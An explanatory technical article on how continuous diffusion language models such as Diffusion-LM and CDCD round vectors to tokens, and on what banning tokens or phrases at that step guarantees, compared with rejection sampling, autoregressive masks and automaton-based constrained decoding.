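# Banning tokens at the rounding step of continuous diffusion language models

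## How does a continuous diffusion language model turn vectors into words?

A continuous diffusion language model generates text by gradually removing noise from a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each position in the text. It works on all positions at once, then converts the vectors into tokens in a final step called rounding. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The autoregressive models behind most chatbots instead write one token at a time from left to right, and each choice depends on the tokens before it.

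Rounding is an obvious place to ban a word. To keep a certain name or slur out of a text, a user can remove its tokens from the list of candidates so that the program cannot choose them. But denoising is over by then, and the network did it without the ban as an input, so the rest of the sentence may already depend on the forbidden word. How much this harms the text depends on where the vectors come from and how the last step turns them into words, and two papers from 2022 settled much of that.

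### From tokens to noise and back

The process starts from an embedding table, which holds one vector, called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. A text of n tokens becomes n vectors of d numbers each. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) used d = 16 for restaurant reviews and d = 128 for five-sentence stories with a vocabulary of 11,000 words. Diffusion-LM learns the table together with the rest of the model, and words of the same part of speech tend to end up with embeddings near one another.

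For training, the program takes a real text, looks up its embeddings and adds Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers drawn from a bell curve. At noise level t the noisy vectors are

x(t) = a(t) · x0 + b(t) · ε

where x0 stands for the clean vectors and ε for the noise. As t rises, a(t) shrinks and b(t) grows, until practically nothing of the text is left. A neural network, the denoiser, receives x(t) and t and learns to undo the damage. It is usually a Transformer that processes all positions together, so its estimate for one position draws on the vectors at all the others. Whatever coherence the finished sentence has comes from here.

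Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. The denoiser estimates the noise-free vectors of the whole sequence, and this clean-vector estimate is written x̂0. The program combines the estimate with slightly less noise than before and returns the result to the denoiser for a better one. Diffusion-LM repeats this 2,000 times for a story and 200 times for a restaurant review.

Then comes rounding. Diffusion-LM uses a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities adding up to 1. At each position the softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the program takes the most probable one. In symbols, the probability of a text w given the final vectors is a product over positions:

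p(w | x0) = p(w₁ | x₁) · p(w₂ | x₂) · … · p(wₙ | xₙ)

Because of the product form, each word choice depends only on the vector at its own position. The rounding step does not check whether a verb agrees with its subject, so if they agree, it is because the denoiser had already made their vectors consistent.

### Why the vectors miss the embeddings

Ideally, every final vector would lie exactly on some token's embedding, and rounding would only require looking up that token. Li and colleagues found that in their early models, the vectors failed to settle on a single word. They traced the problem to the training target. In a common recipe for diffusion models, the network predicts the average position of the next, slightly less noisy vectors. At most noise levels, that target is itself a noisy vector. The loss (the error that training reduces) reflects the need to end on a word only at the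 noise levels closest to zero.

Their remedy was to make the network predict x0 at every noise level. The new loss adds up, over all t, the squared distance

‖f(x(t), t) − x0‖²

where f is the denoiser. On paper this is a small change. The average position of the next vectors is a weighted sum of x0 and x(t), and the program already has x(t), so an error in the old target is simply an error in x0 multiplied by some factor c(t). But c(t) equals 1 at the very last denoising step and is much smaller at most of the others. The old loss therefore gave little weight to x0 except near the end. The new one drops the factor, and the network has to output clean vectors every time. Li and colleagues report that models trained this way quickly learn to place x0 precisely on a word embedding.

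Their experiment compared the new target with another standard choice, predicting the noise ε. Noise prediction worked for small embeddings but collapsed as d grew, while predicting x0 did well at every size tested. The comparison scored the fluency of 500 generated samples, not the distance between vectors and embeddings, so it is stronger evidence that predicting x0 works than for the explanation of why it works. Li and colleagues also added clamping, which replaces the clean-vector estimate with the nearest embeddings at generation steps before the last.

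A better target cannot remove every miss, because a second cause affects even a perfect denoiser. The guess that minimises squared error is the mean of all the clean vectors that could have produced the noisy input, weighted by how probable each one is. While two words are still plausible, the best guess lies between their vectors.

### CDCD and the average of embeddings

The second founding design makes this average explicit. Dieleman, Sartran and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous diffusion for categorical data*, a paper known by the abbreviation CDCD, trained a denoiser that outputs probabilities instead of vectors. At each position it gives every one of 32,000 tokens a probability pᵢ, much as a classifier would. The clean-vector estimate is then the probability-weighted average of the embeddings eᵢ:

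x̂0 = p₁ · e₁ + p₂ · e₂ + … + p_V · e_V

Here V is the size of the vocabulary. The name for this method, score interpolation, comes from the theory of diffusion. The score is the direction in which a noisy vector becomes more probable, and a sampler needs it at every step. CDCD uses a simple noise rule, x = x0 + t · ε, so if the clean token were known to be number i, the score would be (eᵢ − x)/t². There are only V such possibilities. Averaging them with the predicted probabilities gives

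score = Σ pᵢ · (eᵢ − x)/t² = (x̂0 − x)/t²

and the whole calculation reduces to finding x̂0. A sampling step that lowers the noise level from t to t − Δ moves each vector a fraction Δ/t of the way towards the current x̂0. CDCD takes 200 such steps in its standard setting.

Early on, the probabilities are spread over many tokens and x̂0 is a blend of their embeddings. As the noise falls, one token usually comes to dominate and the blend moves towards its embedding. Dieleman and colleagues count this as an advantage over diffusion on discrete tokens, where a model has to fix some tokens early and may have trouble correcting them. Their model "only commits to specific tokens at the very end". This also complicates banning a token, because a banned word can influence its neighbours through the blend for a hundred steps before the model has chosen any token.

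In a made-up two-dimensional table, let "tea" have the embedding (1, 0) and "coffee" (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. If the denoiser gives tea a probability of 0.7 and coffee 0.3, the average embedding is (0.88, 0.24), which has a length of about 0.91 and so is shorter than either token's embedding. It is 0.27 from tea and 0.63 from coffee, so the nearest-embedding rule picks tea. If the table also contains "cocoa" at (0.96, 0.28), the average is only 0.09 from cocoa, so the rule picks cocoa even though the denoiser gave it zero probability. Real tables have more dimensions and more room between tokens, but the same result is still possible.

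Recent work confirms that the estimates stay blended. In *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Davis, Roos and colleagues (2026) tracked the denoiser's probabilities during generation in a model whose embeddings are one-hot vectors (all zeros except for a single 1). The probabilities never became fully certain at any noise level, so the estimate never exactly matched a clean token's embedding. *Scaling and Distilling Text Embeddings for Better Diffusibility* (2026) notes that embeddings that reflect a token's context do not fill the space either, so a model can still generate a vector that represents no word.

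### Nearest embedding or highest dot product?

Since the final vectors fall between embeddings, the rounding rule has real work to do. One natural rule picks the token whose embedding is nearest. Another picks the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with the vector, which is how many softmax layers compute their scores. Expanding the squared distance shows when the two agree:

‖x − eᵢ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 x · eᵢ + ‖eᵢ‖²

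The first term, ‖x‖², is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the choice. The nearest embedding is therefore the one with the largest value of x · eᵢ − ½‖eᵢ‖². If all embeddings have the same length, the last term is also the same for every token, and only the dot product matters. Ranking tokens by distance or by dot product then gives the same order, so both rules choose the same replacement when the top token is banned.

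When embeddings have unequal lengths, the distance and dot-product rules can disagree badly. Suppose the embeddings are A = (1, 0) and B = (2, 1). For a vector that lies exactly on A, the distance rule picks A. But the vector's dot product is 1 with A and 2 with B, so the dot-product rule picks B because B is longer. A softmax layer can correct for this by subtracting half the squared length of each token's embedding from that token's score.

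CDCD's embeddings do have equal length, because Dieleman and colleagues scale each one to √d, which is 16 for their d = 256. Without this scaling, the embeddings would grow without limit during training, because CDCD's loss rewards telling the right token from the others and so pushes the embeddings apart. A loss based only on denoising error can instead make jointly learned embeddings collapse to a single vector, since that makes denoising trivial. Plaid (2023) also fixes the length of its embeddings, at 1.

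The same algebra has a probabilistic interpretation. Suppose all tokens are equally likely beforehand and only one noisy vector is observed. For embeddings of equal length, Davis and colleagues write the probability of each token as a softmax of its dot product with the vector, scaled according to the noise level. The nearest embedding is therefore the most probable token when the rest of the sentence is ignored. A denoiser also uses the rest of the sentence, so its probabilities can favour a different token.

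Dieleman and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in the final step. Their default was to run the denoiser once more after the last sampling step and take the token with the highest predicted probability at each position. The alternative skipped the extra run and took the token nearest to the predicted embedding. A separate autoregressive language model with 1.3 billion parameters then scored the texts by negative log-likelihood, where lower means less surprising. The result was 4.392 with the extra run and 4.394 without it. The gap is smaller than the standard error of 0.004 on each figure, and the variety of the words, measured by entropy, was 7.237 in both cases. (This is a test of an extra run against none. It does not pit the nearest embedding against the highest dot product, which could not differ in CDCD anyway.)

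The tie is expected when the denoiser is nearly certain at the end. If one token has a probability close to 1, the average x̂0 is very close to that token's embedding, and both methods pick it. CDCD stops at a noise level of 1, where Dieleman and colleagues found that the original tokens could still be predicted with complete accuracy. A rough calculation shows why. Two embeddings of length 16 at right angles are about 22.6 apart, so a vector has to move more than 11 units towards the wrong one before the nearest embedding changes. Noise of standard deviation 1 moves it about 1 unit in that direction. Li and colleagues had already noticed that a little noise rarely changes an embedding's nearest neighbour in Diffusion-LM. These results apply to ordinary rounding, where the full vocabulary is available.

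### Perplexity and entropy

The score in that experiment belongs to a family of measures that recurs throughout research on these models. The usual form is generative perplexity: a separate language model reads the generated text and reports how surprising it finds each token. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) gives the formula, with GPT-2 Large, an older autoregressive model from OpenAI, as the judge:

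generative perplexity = exp( − average of log p(token | preceding tokens) )

It is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, so CDCD's 4.392 corresponds to a perplexity of about 81 if the logarithms are natural ones. Researchers read a low value as a sign of fluency. Repetitive text also scores low, however, because a judge that has just read a phrase three times is not surprised by the fourth. The usual safeguard is unigram entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads its tokens over the vocabulary:

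entropy = − Σ q(v) · log q(v)

where q(v) is the share of the text that consists of token v. A text that repeats one word has an entropy of zero.

CDCD's results show why neither number is enough. The first row below is for real text from the training data, the second is for the standard model, and the others are for the same model with one sampling setting changed. Score temperature controls how strongly the sampler follows its estimates. The guidance scale amplifies the prompt's influence.

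| Text | Negative log-likelihood | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 3.389 | 7.179 |
| CDCD, standard settings | 4.392 | 7.237 |
| CDCD, score temperature 0.5 | 2.830 | 6.558 |
| CDCD, guidance scale 16 | 3.580 | 7.100 |

At a score temperature of 0.5, the model looks better than human writing on likelihood, but the drop in entropy shows that its text is less varied. The last row is more troubling because its likelihood and entropy are both close to those of real text, yet Dieleman and colleagues found that samples made with high guidance scales tend to contain many repeated phrases. Entropy ignores the order of tokens, so a phrase made of varied tokens can recur without lowering it much.

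Several papers from 2026 make the objection precise. Franca and Tong, in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show that a generator can achieve the lowest possible perplexity by always emitting the single text that is most predictable under the judge model. Adding an entropy requirement does not help much. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* proves that, for any two measures that average scores given to each text separately, a generator with at most two outputs can match the best available trade-off. Such a generator could repeat two fluent documents with rich vocabularies. Pynadath and colleagues, in *Generative Frontiers*, cite earlier work in which minor changes in entropy reversed the ranking of two methods. They therefore recommend plotting perplexity against entropy over a range of settings rather than comparing methods on a single pair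 of numbers.

Most papers still report these measures, which are useful for comparing versions of one model at similar entropy. They are least reliable where a ban might do harm. If the replacement for a banned word repeats the word next to it, the sentence can score as more fluent than one with an apt but rare synonym.

### Where these models stand in 2026

Diffusion-LM and CDCD were part of a burst of work in 2022 that soon died down. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a timeline in which continuous models dominate the early years and discrete models the later ones. Discrete diffusion corrupts the tokens themselves, by masking them or swapping them for random ones, so it involves no rounding of this kind. Sander Dieleman, the lead author of the CDCD paper, calls the change an extinction in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026). He offers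 two reasons, which he describes as speculative. After ChatGPT, researchers cared more about performance than elegance, and the first scaling results for continuous models were discouraging because Plaid needed 64 times as much computation as an autoregressive model to reach the same likelihood.

*Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later reported a smaller gap. It rebuilt Plaid with a modern architecture, called the result RePlaid, and tested it under the same conditions as discrete models. The gap to autoregressive models shrank to a factor of 20, compared with 14 for MDLM and 22 for Duo, two leading discrete models. RePlaid also illustrates the measurement problem. With 1,024 sampling steps, and with each prediction fed back to the denoiser at the next step, its generative perplexity fell to about 21. But its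 entropy at high step counts was the lowest of all the models compared, and its score on a measure that accounts for diversity got worse.

Dieleman attributes the revival mainly to speed, because developers can compress a continuous model's many denoising steps into a few more easily than a discrete model's. Size is no longer an obstacle either. Davis and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SemiCat, which beat discrete diffusion models of the same size on four of six question-answering benchmarks, though the better of two autoregressive models scored higher than SemiCat on all six. SemiCat is a hybrid that fixes tokens at random moments throughout generation, so it has no single rounding step at the end.

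Other recent models have moved away from the embedding table. Some represent each token as a string of bits, and some use context-dependent embeddings that need a learned decoder to turn them back into text. But the original design is still in use. Sigma, the model presented in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026), takes its learned token embeddings from the Plaid line of models. RePlaid finishes much as CDCD did in 2022, by taking the highest-scoring token at each position once the noise is almost gone.

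## What does a ban at the rounding step guarantee?

A ban at the rounding step, or restricted rounding, is ordinary rounding with a shorter list of candidates. The candidates come from the allowed set A, which is the vocabulary minus the banned tokens. In a model that rounds to the nearest embedding, the program takes the final vector xᵢ at each position i and picks

wᵢ = the token v in A for which ‖xᵢ − e_v‖² is smallest

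Other models round by predicted probability, which a softmax computes from the denoiser's score s_v for each token v, known as a logit. Here the program sets the logits of all banned tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the probabilities become

p_v = exp(s_v) / Σ exp(s_u), with the sum over all u in A, if v is allowed

p_v = 0, if v is banned

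and the program picks the most probable token as usual. The proof that no banned token can appear is the same for both forms:

1. At every position the program picks a token from A, and A contains no banned token.
2. The text consists of these picks and nothing else, so it contains no banned token.

The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the vectors. Even if a vector lies exactly on a banned token's embedding or is pure noise, the program picks an allowed token, as long as the allowed set A contains at least one. The guarantee also holds if the program samples tokens according to their probabilities, because banned tokens have probability zero.

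The guarantee depends on setting the banned token's logit to minus infinity. Subtracting 10 instead would only divide the token's odds by about 22,000. Denoisers are often nearly certain by the last step, and a token with odds of a million to one in its favor would still have odds of about 45 to 1 after the penalty.

The ban also has to apply to the component that writes the text. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compared a nearest-embedding lookup with the decoder of a model called ELF-M on 512 of the model's samples. The two agreed on 96% of tokens at the final step. If a developer removed a word from the lookup table but printed the decoder's choices, the word could still appear.

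Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, work out when the two forms of rounding agree. In their model, a token's logit is the sum of a network score f_v, which reflects the context, and a term for how close its embedding is to the vector. With embeddings of equal length, the nearest token j also has the highest logit if, for every rival v,

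(‖x − e_v‖² − ‖x − e_j‖²) / (2h²) > f_v − f_j

where x is the vector after rescaling and h is the ratio of noise to signal. The left side grows as the noise falls, so disagreements become rarer towards the end. When they do occur under a ban, the two forms choose different substitutes, but both substitutes come from A.

The guarantee covers only individual tokens. An unwanted phrase can still appear if each of its tokens is allowed, and so can an unwanted word if the model spells it out in smaller allowed tokens.

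### Two meanings of "exact"

A developer who calls this kind of ban exact usually means that it never fails, which is the output guarantee. Research on constrained generation tends to use the word more strictly. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025), for example, asks for samples that satisfy the constraint and also preserve the model's underlying distribution. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, write the target as a conditional distribution. For a token ban it is

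P(w | no banned token) = P(w) / G

for every text w without a banned token, and zero for the rest. P(w) is the probability that the unrestricted model generates w, and G is the probability that one of its samples contains no banned token. Dividing by G raises all the allowed texts by the same factor. If one of them was twice as likely as another before the ban, it still is afterwards. Li and colleagues likewise define controlled generation as sampling from a conditional distribution, though their method only approximates it.

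Restricted rounding gives the output guarantee but does not sample from the conditional distribution. Imagine a model that can write only three texts, and suppose that "tea" has the nearest allowed embedding when "coffee" is banned:

| Text | No ban | Conditional distribution | Restricted rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| drank tea | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| drank water | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| ground coffee | 40% | 0% | 0% |
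| ground tea | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The conditional distribution divides the 40% among texts that the model already generates, whereas restricted rounding moves all of it to "ground tea", a text the model never generates without the ban.

Restricted rounding leaves a sample with no banned token unchanged, because the top choice at every position is still available. It therefore gives each allowed text at least its original probability P(w), which is G times its conditional probability. So the probability of any event differs by at most 1 − G between the restricted-rounding and conditional distributions. In the example, G is 0.6 and the difference for "ground tea" is 0.4, the maximum possible.

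If a word turns up in one sample out of a thousand, banning it at rounding changes the overall distribution very little, but the change falls entirely on the samples that would have contained the word. If a prompt's natural answer is the banned word, G for that prompt is close to zero, and the limit guarantees little.

### Discarding whole samples

Rejection sampling is a simple way to guarantee both that the output contains no banned tokens and that it follows the model's original distribution conditioned on containing none. The program generates a text with ordinary rounding, checks it for banned tokens, and starts again from fresh noise if it finds one. Each allowed text w is then returned with probability P(w)/G, where P(w) is its probability under ordinary rounding and G is the total probability of all allowed texts.

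The price is the discarded work. On average the program needs 1/G samples for each one that it keeps. Suppose that every position has the same chance q of holding a banned token, independently of the others. Then for a text of n tokens

G = (1 − q)ⁿ

and the share of samples that survive is:

| Chance per position | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.4% | 97.5% | 90.3% |
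| 0.1% | 93.8% | 77.4% | 35.9% |
| 1% | 52.6% | 7.6% | 0.003% |

At a rate of 1% per token, about 53% of 64-token samples pass, so the program needs 1.9 attempts on average. Only about 8% of 256-token samples pass, which raises the average to 13 attempts. At 1,024 tokens, the average would be more than 29,000.

These are averages, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that there is no limit on how many samples the program may have to reject. To have a 95% chance of at least one accepted sample, the program needs 4 attempts when samples are 64 tokens long and 38 when they are 256 tokens long.

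The independence assumption is probably pessimistic. Names and technical terms tend to recur within a text, so their occurrences are concentrated in fewer texts. At a rate of 1%, a 256-token text contains 2.56 banned tokens on average. If they always came in groups of ten, about 26% of texts would contain any and 74% would contain none, compared with 8% under independence. One percent is also a high rate for a single word, though a long list of banned words could reach it.

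Rejection takes more computation for a continuous diffusion model than for an autoregressive one. An autoregressive program can abandon a text as soon as a banned token appears, and *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* saves further work by ruling out beginnings that cannot lead to a valid text. A continuous model's tokens all appear at the end, so every rejected sample wastes a full run of the denoiser. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, measured 33.3 seconds for one ordinary 64-token sample from Plaid when generating one text at a time. If each position had a 1% chance of a banned token, getting a text without one would take a little over a minute on average.

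A ban on one uncommon word is a much milder condition than the strict output formats, such as function calls, that Dang and Ermon (2026) study in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*. They dismiss rejection as infeasible for masked diffusion models in that setting because so few samples pass. On one benchmark, only 4.4% of random samples from a model called Dream-7B met the required format.

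A developer can also combine the two methods by allowing k attempts and applying restricted rounding to the last one if all k contain a banned token. The output guarantee then always holds, and the largest possible gap from the conditional distribution shrinks from 1 − G to (1 − G)ᵏ. For the 64-token case above, four attempts reduce it from 47% to 5%.

### Why an earlier ban can fail

A program can guarantee a ban only by enforcing it at rounding, when the tokens are chosen, or later. For example, it can check each sample after rounding and discard those that contain a banned token. A ban that acts only on the vectors can fail even when the program applies it perfectly at every step.

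Take three tokens whose embeddings have length 1 and lie in a plane. The banned one points in the direction 0° and the two allowed ones point to +40° and −40°:

banned: (1, 0)

allowed: (0.766, 0.643) and (0.766, −0.643)

Suppose the program sets the banned token's probability to zero throughout generation, and the denoiser gives the two allowed tokens equal probability. Score interpolation, CDCD's method of averaging embeddings weighted by probability, then places the clean-vector estimate midway between the two allowed embeddings, at (0.766, 0). This point is 0.234 from the banned embedding and 0.643 from each allowed one. Ordinary rounding to the nearest embedding therefore prints the banned token, just as it printed "cocoa" instead of "tea" or "coffee" in the earlier example.

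The midpoint is closer to the banned embedding at any angle below 90°, not just at 40°. Rescaling the estimate to length 1, an option that Dieleman and colleagues tested in CDCD, makes this worse by moving the midpoint to (1, 0), exactly onto the banned embedding.

Jiang and colleagues note that a probability-weighted average of the embeddings always lies in their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. If banned tokens have zero probability, the estimate stays in the convex hull of the allowed embeddings, but that region can include points whose nearest embedding is a banned one.

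The failure needs some remaining uncertainty. In the example, the banned token wins until one of the allowed tokens has a probability of about 72%. Jiang and colleagues give a general condition that is slightly stricter. Let D be the largest distance between any two embeddings and Δ the smallest. Ordinary rounding of the average is sure to return token j if

D · (1 − p_j) < Δ/2

Here D is 1.286 and Δ is 0.684, so a probability above 73% is enough. A model that is nearly certain at the end, as CDCD usually is, would rarely fail in this way. But a ban may prolong the uncertainty if it removes the most likely token and leaves two substitutes about equally likely.

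Noise can also make the ban fail. Suppose the final vector is an allowed embedding plus noise of standard deviation σ, and a banned embedding lies at distance r from the allowed one. Davis and colleagues show that the difference between the final vector's squared distances to two embeddings is normally distributed, so the chance that the banned embedding is nearer is Φ(−r/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is 2.3% when r is four times σ. It is negligible for CDCD's well-separated embeddings, but never exactly zero.

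Rounding by probability has the same weakness. If the program masks the banned logit at every sampling step but not in the last run of the denoiser, that run receives a vector close to the banned embedding and may give the banned token the highest probability. Guidance has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues steered Plaid towards required patterns at every step, then rounded over the full vocabulary, and 68% to 96% of samples complied, depending on the type of pattern.

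Clamping is a borderline case because it can choose the tokens before rounding. If the program replaces each vector in the last estimate with the nearest allowed embedding and adds no more noise, ordinary rounding only looks up the token for each embedding. It cannot return a banned token, provided that no two tokens share an embedding. In a hybrid such as SemiCat, which fixes tokens at random moments during generation, the program would have to apply the mask each time it fixes a token.

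### How an autoregressive mask differs

Programs that generate text with autoregressive models routinely use the same operation, setting the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before choosing each token. The proof of the output guarantee is the same as before. In one of their comparisons, Dieleman and colleagues banned the autoregressive model's end-of-sentence token so that every text ran to full length.

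A ban takes effect later in a continuous diffusion model than in an autoregressive one. Suppose a model would have written "ground coffee beans". An autoregressive model with "coffee" banned might choose "tea" instead. It then chooses the third word with "ground tea" as its input, so it can continue with "leaves". A continuous diffusion model has already finished the vector for "beans" before the mask removes "coffee". Rounding treats each position separately, so if "tea" replaces "coffee", the result is "ground tea beans".

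Kim and colleagues explain why autoregressive methods do not carry over to continuous models. These methods filter the next token based on the text so far, but a continuous model never has partial text, only vectors for the whole sequence.

The autoregressive mask does not sample from the conditional distribution either. Lipkin and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes two letters, each of them a or b, under the rule that the second letter must be a. The model starts with a 90% of the time, but then almost always continues with b:

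| Text | No rule | Conditional distribution | Autoregressive mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.9% | 8.3% | 90% |
| ab | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| ba | 9.9% | 91.7% | 10% |
| bb | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The mask doesn't affect the first letter, so the program still starts with a 90% of the time and then has to produce a text that the model hardly ever writes. To follow the conditional distribution, it would have to account for the rule when choosing the first letter and start with b in most cases. If a diffusion model had this distribution, restricted rounding would give the same 90% and 10%, because it would turn every "ab" into "aa" and every "bb" into "ba". The two methods give different results only when something follows the changed token.

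A longer example from Lipkin and colleagues limits each word to five letters. The text "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" obeys the limit so far but has no good continuation. An autoregressive program can detect this problem from Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens at the current step. A small Z means that the mask has removed nearly all of the model's probability. The lower the product of a text's Z values, the more over-represented the text is. The program can therefore generate several texts at once and favour those with a high product, which brings the results closer to the conditional distribution.

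The same weighting is valid for restricted rounding when the program draws tokens at random from the masked probabilities, but it helps little. By the last step the denoiser usually puts almost all the probability at each position on one token, so Z is close to 1 at most positions and close to 0 wherever the ban has removed that token. A text with such a removal therefore gets almost no weight, which is much the same as discarding it.

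Some recent designs fall between the two types. *CoDAR* (2026) generates its vectors by continuous diffusion but replaces rounding with an autoregressive Transformer, which generates the tokens from left to right using all the vectors. In its tests with 768-dimensional vectors, this decoder recovered 91.5% of tokens, compared with 29.7% for a linear layer that treats each position separately. A logit mask in such a decoder gives the output guarantee, and the words to the right of a replacement can adapt to it, but they still depend on vectors that the diffusion model produced without the ban.

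## Can rounding also exclude phrases and spelled-out words?

Restricted rounding excludes the tokens on its list, but a tokenizer often has several entries for one word. OpenAI's help page on token bans gives the example of "time", which is token 2435 on its own and token 640 with a space in front, so a ban has to list both. Capitalized forms double the number again. In *Gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 outputs non-English words when logit_bias is set*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, xiao.lu lists four entries for one word: "online", " online", "Online" and " Online". Another user on the thread banned the two tokens of "Hello World" and asked GPT-4o to say it anyway, and the answer contained "hello, world!", built from other tokens.

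A model can also spell a word out in pieces. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?* that " cat" may be one token, a space followed by "cat", or smaller fragments, and that the number of splits grows exponentially with length. A ten-character string has up to 2⁹ = 512 splits, because each of the nine gaps between characters either is a token boundary or isn't. Language models seldom use the unusual splits. Zheng and colleagues found that models kept writing the standard split even when the prompt was split into tokens at random.

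Rounding probably makes spelled-out words even rarer, because it cannot add positions. If the denoiser produced a single vector for a word, the program can spell that word in two tokens only if the neighbouring position happens to supply the missing piece. A capitalised or plural form that is a single token fits in the same position, so it is more likely to get past the ban.

Banning all the pieces as well does far too much damage. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning its first token removes every other word that starts with that token. Banning 8,000 overused words and phrases this way reduced writing quality to 28 out of 100. In *Don't Say It!*, a study of the word-guessing game Taboo, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) banned every token that was a prefix of a forbidden stem or started with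 one, which also blocked some harmless words.

Autoregressive programs have a neater standard solution, which *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes. They mask the last token of a banned sequence only when the tokens just written match the rest of it. This method needs earlier tokens to check, and a continuous model has none until rounding.

### Why a phrase needs more than a list of tokens

Each token of a banned phrase may be harmless by itself. Suppose that at the final step a model gives "New" a probability of 0.9 and "Old" 0.1 at position 1, and "York" 0.8 and "Jersey" 0.2 at position 2. Ordinary rounding produces "New York", which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a developer bans only that phrase, the most probable remaining pair is "New Jersey" at 0.18, followed by "Old York" at 0.08 and "Old Jersey" at 0.02.

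A position-by-position ban cannot leave exactly those three pairs. It must allow "New" at position 1 to permit "New Jersey" and "York" at position 2 to permit "Old York", so "New York" is also allowed.

The program could instead round from left to right and mask "York" whenever it has just written "New". Here that correctly gives "New Jersey". But suppose the probabilities were 0.6 for "New", 0.4 for "Old", 0.95 for "York" and 0.05 for "Jersey". The program would still write "New" first and then have to write "Jersey", although "New Jersey" has a probability of 0.03 and "Old York" has a probability of 0.38. To avoid such mistakes it has to compare whole texts, and a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ texts of length n.

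### Turning the ban into an automaton

A finite automaton makes the comparison manageable. It is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text one symbol at a time and changes state according to fixed rules. For the "New York" ban, three states are enough:

- State 0: the last token was not "New".
- State 1: the last token was "New".
- Dead state: the phrase has occurred.

"New" leads to state 1, "York" leads from state 1 to the dead state, and everything else leads to state 0. Nothing leads out of the dead state.

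Two beginnings that end in the same state have the same allowed continuations, so the program needs to keep only the more probable one. This is dynamic programming. If pᵢ(v) is the probability of token v at position i, then the best probability of reaching state q after i tokens is

best(i, q) = max of best(i − 1, q′) · pᵢ(v)

over all states q′ and tokens v for which v leads from q′ to q. After position 1, the best values are 0.1 for state 0 ("Old") and 0.9 for state 1 ("New"). At position 2, "Old York", "Old Jersey" and "New Jersey" all lead to state 0, and the program keeps the last of these, at 0.18. With a sum in place of the maximum, the same calculation gives the total allowed probability, 0.28.

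This automaton reads tokens, so it would still miss "New York" in another spelling. The cure is to define the ban over characters and then align it with the tokenizer. For the string "cat", the state is the part of "cat" that the text currently ends with. The program takes each state and each token, runs the token's characters through the automaton, and records the state it reaches:

| Text ends with | after "c" | after "ca" | after "at" | after "t" | after "cat" |
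|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no part of "cat" | "c" | "ca" | no part | no part | dead |
| "c" | "c" | "ca" | dead | no part | dead |
| "ca" | "c" | "ca" | no part | dead | dead |

Whether the model writes "cat", "ca" + "t" or "c" + "at", the text reaches the dead state. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) represents this alignment as a second automaton that reads tokens and outputs their characters. Kim and colleagues, who work with required patterns, stress that the aligned automaton must cover every way of splitting a string into tokens, because otherwise it ignores some of the probability of valid text. Missing a split is worse for a ban, because the forbidden word can then appear in the output.

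The table's automaton also rejects "education", which contains the letters c-a-t. Adding a few states that track word boundaries limits the ban to the whole word, and treating "C" like "c" covers capitals. Inflected forms such as "cats" must then be listed separately. Long lists are manageable, because a standard method for matching many strings at once needs roughly one state per character on the list.

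Other constraints are much harder to express. In *DConstrain*, Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove that a data format with k required fields in any order can need at least 2ᵏ states, which is over a million for 20 fields. Their system avoids this growth by tracking the completed fields while it runs. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* deals with programming languages and other nested structures, which ordinary finite automata cannot fully describe. A ban on words and phrases requires neither field tracking nor a context-free grammar.

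### DINGO finds the most probable allowed text

*DINGO* (Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) applies this dynamic programme to masked diffusion models, which start from a block of mask symbols and replace some of them with tokens at each step. DINGO aligns the automaton with the tokenizer in advance. At every step, it uses the denoiser's probabilities to compute the best path to each state, then traces the winning path back to recover its tokens. A position that stays masked at that step may lead to any state that some token could reach.

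Suresh and colleagues prove two properties, provided that a valid output of the required length exists. The output can always be extended to a text that satisfies the constraint, and no other such output is more probable under the denoiser's current predictions. The second property holds within one block, so a text generated in several blocks may not be the best overall. For n positions, Q states and V tokens, the work grows in proportion to

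n · Q · (Q + V)

The first property is enough for a ban on a string of characters, because every beginning of an allowed text is itself allowed. For a whole-word ban, the program must also test the finished text. If "cat" is banned, a text that ends in "cat" could still continue as "catalogue", so a program that only checks whether an allowed continuation exists would accept "cat" as the last word.

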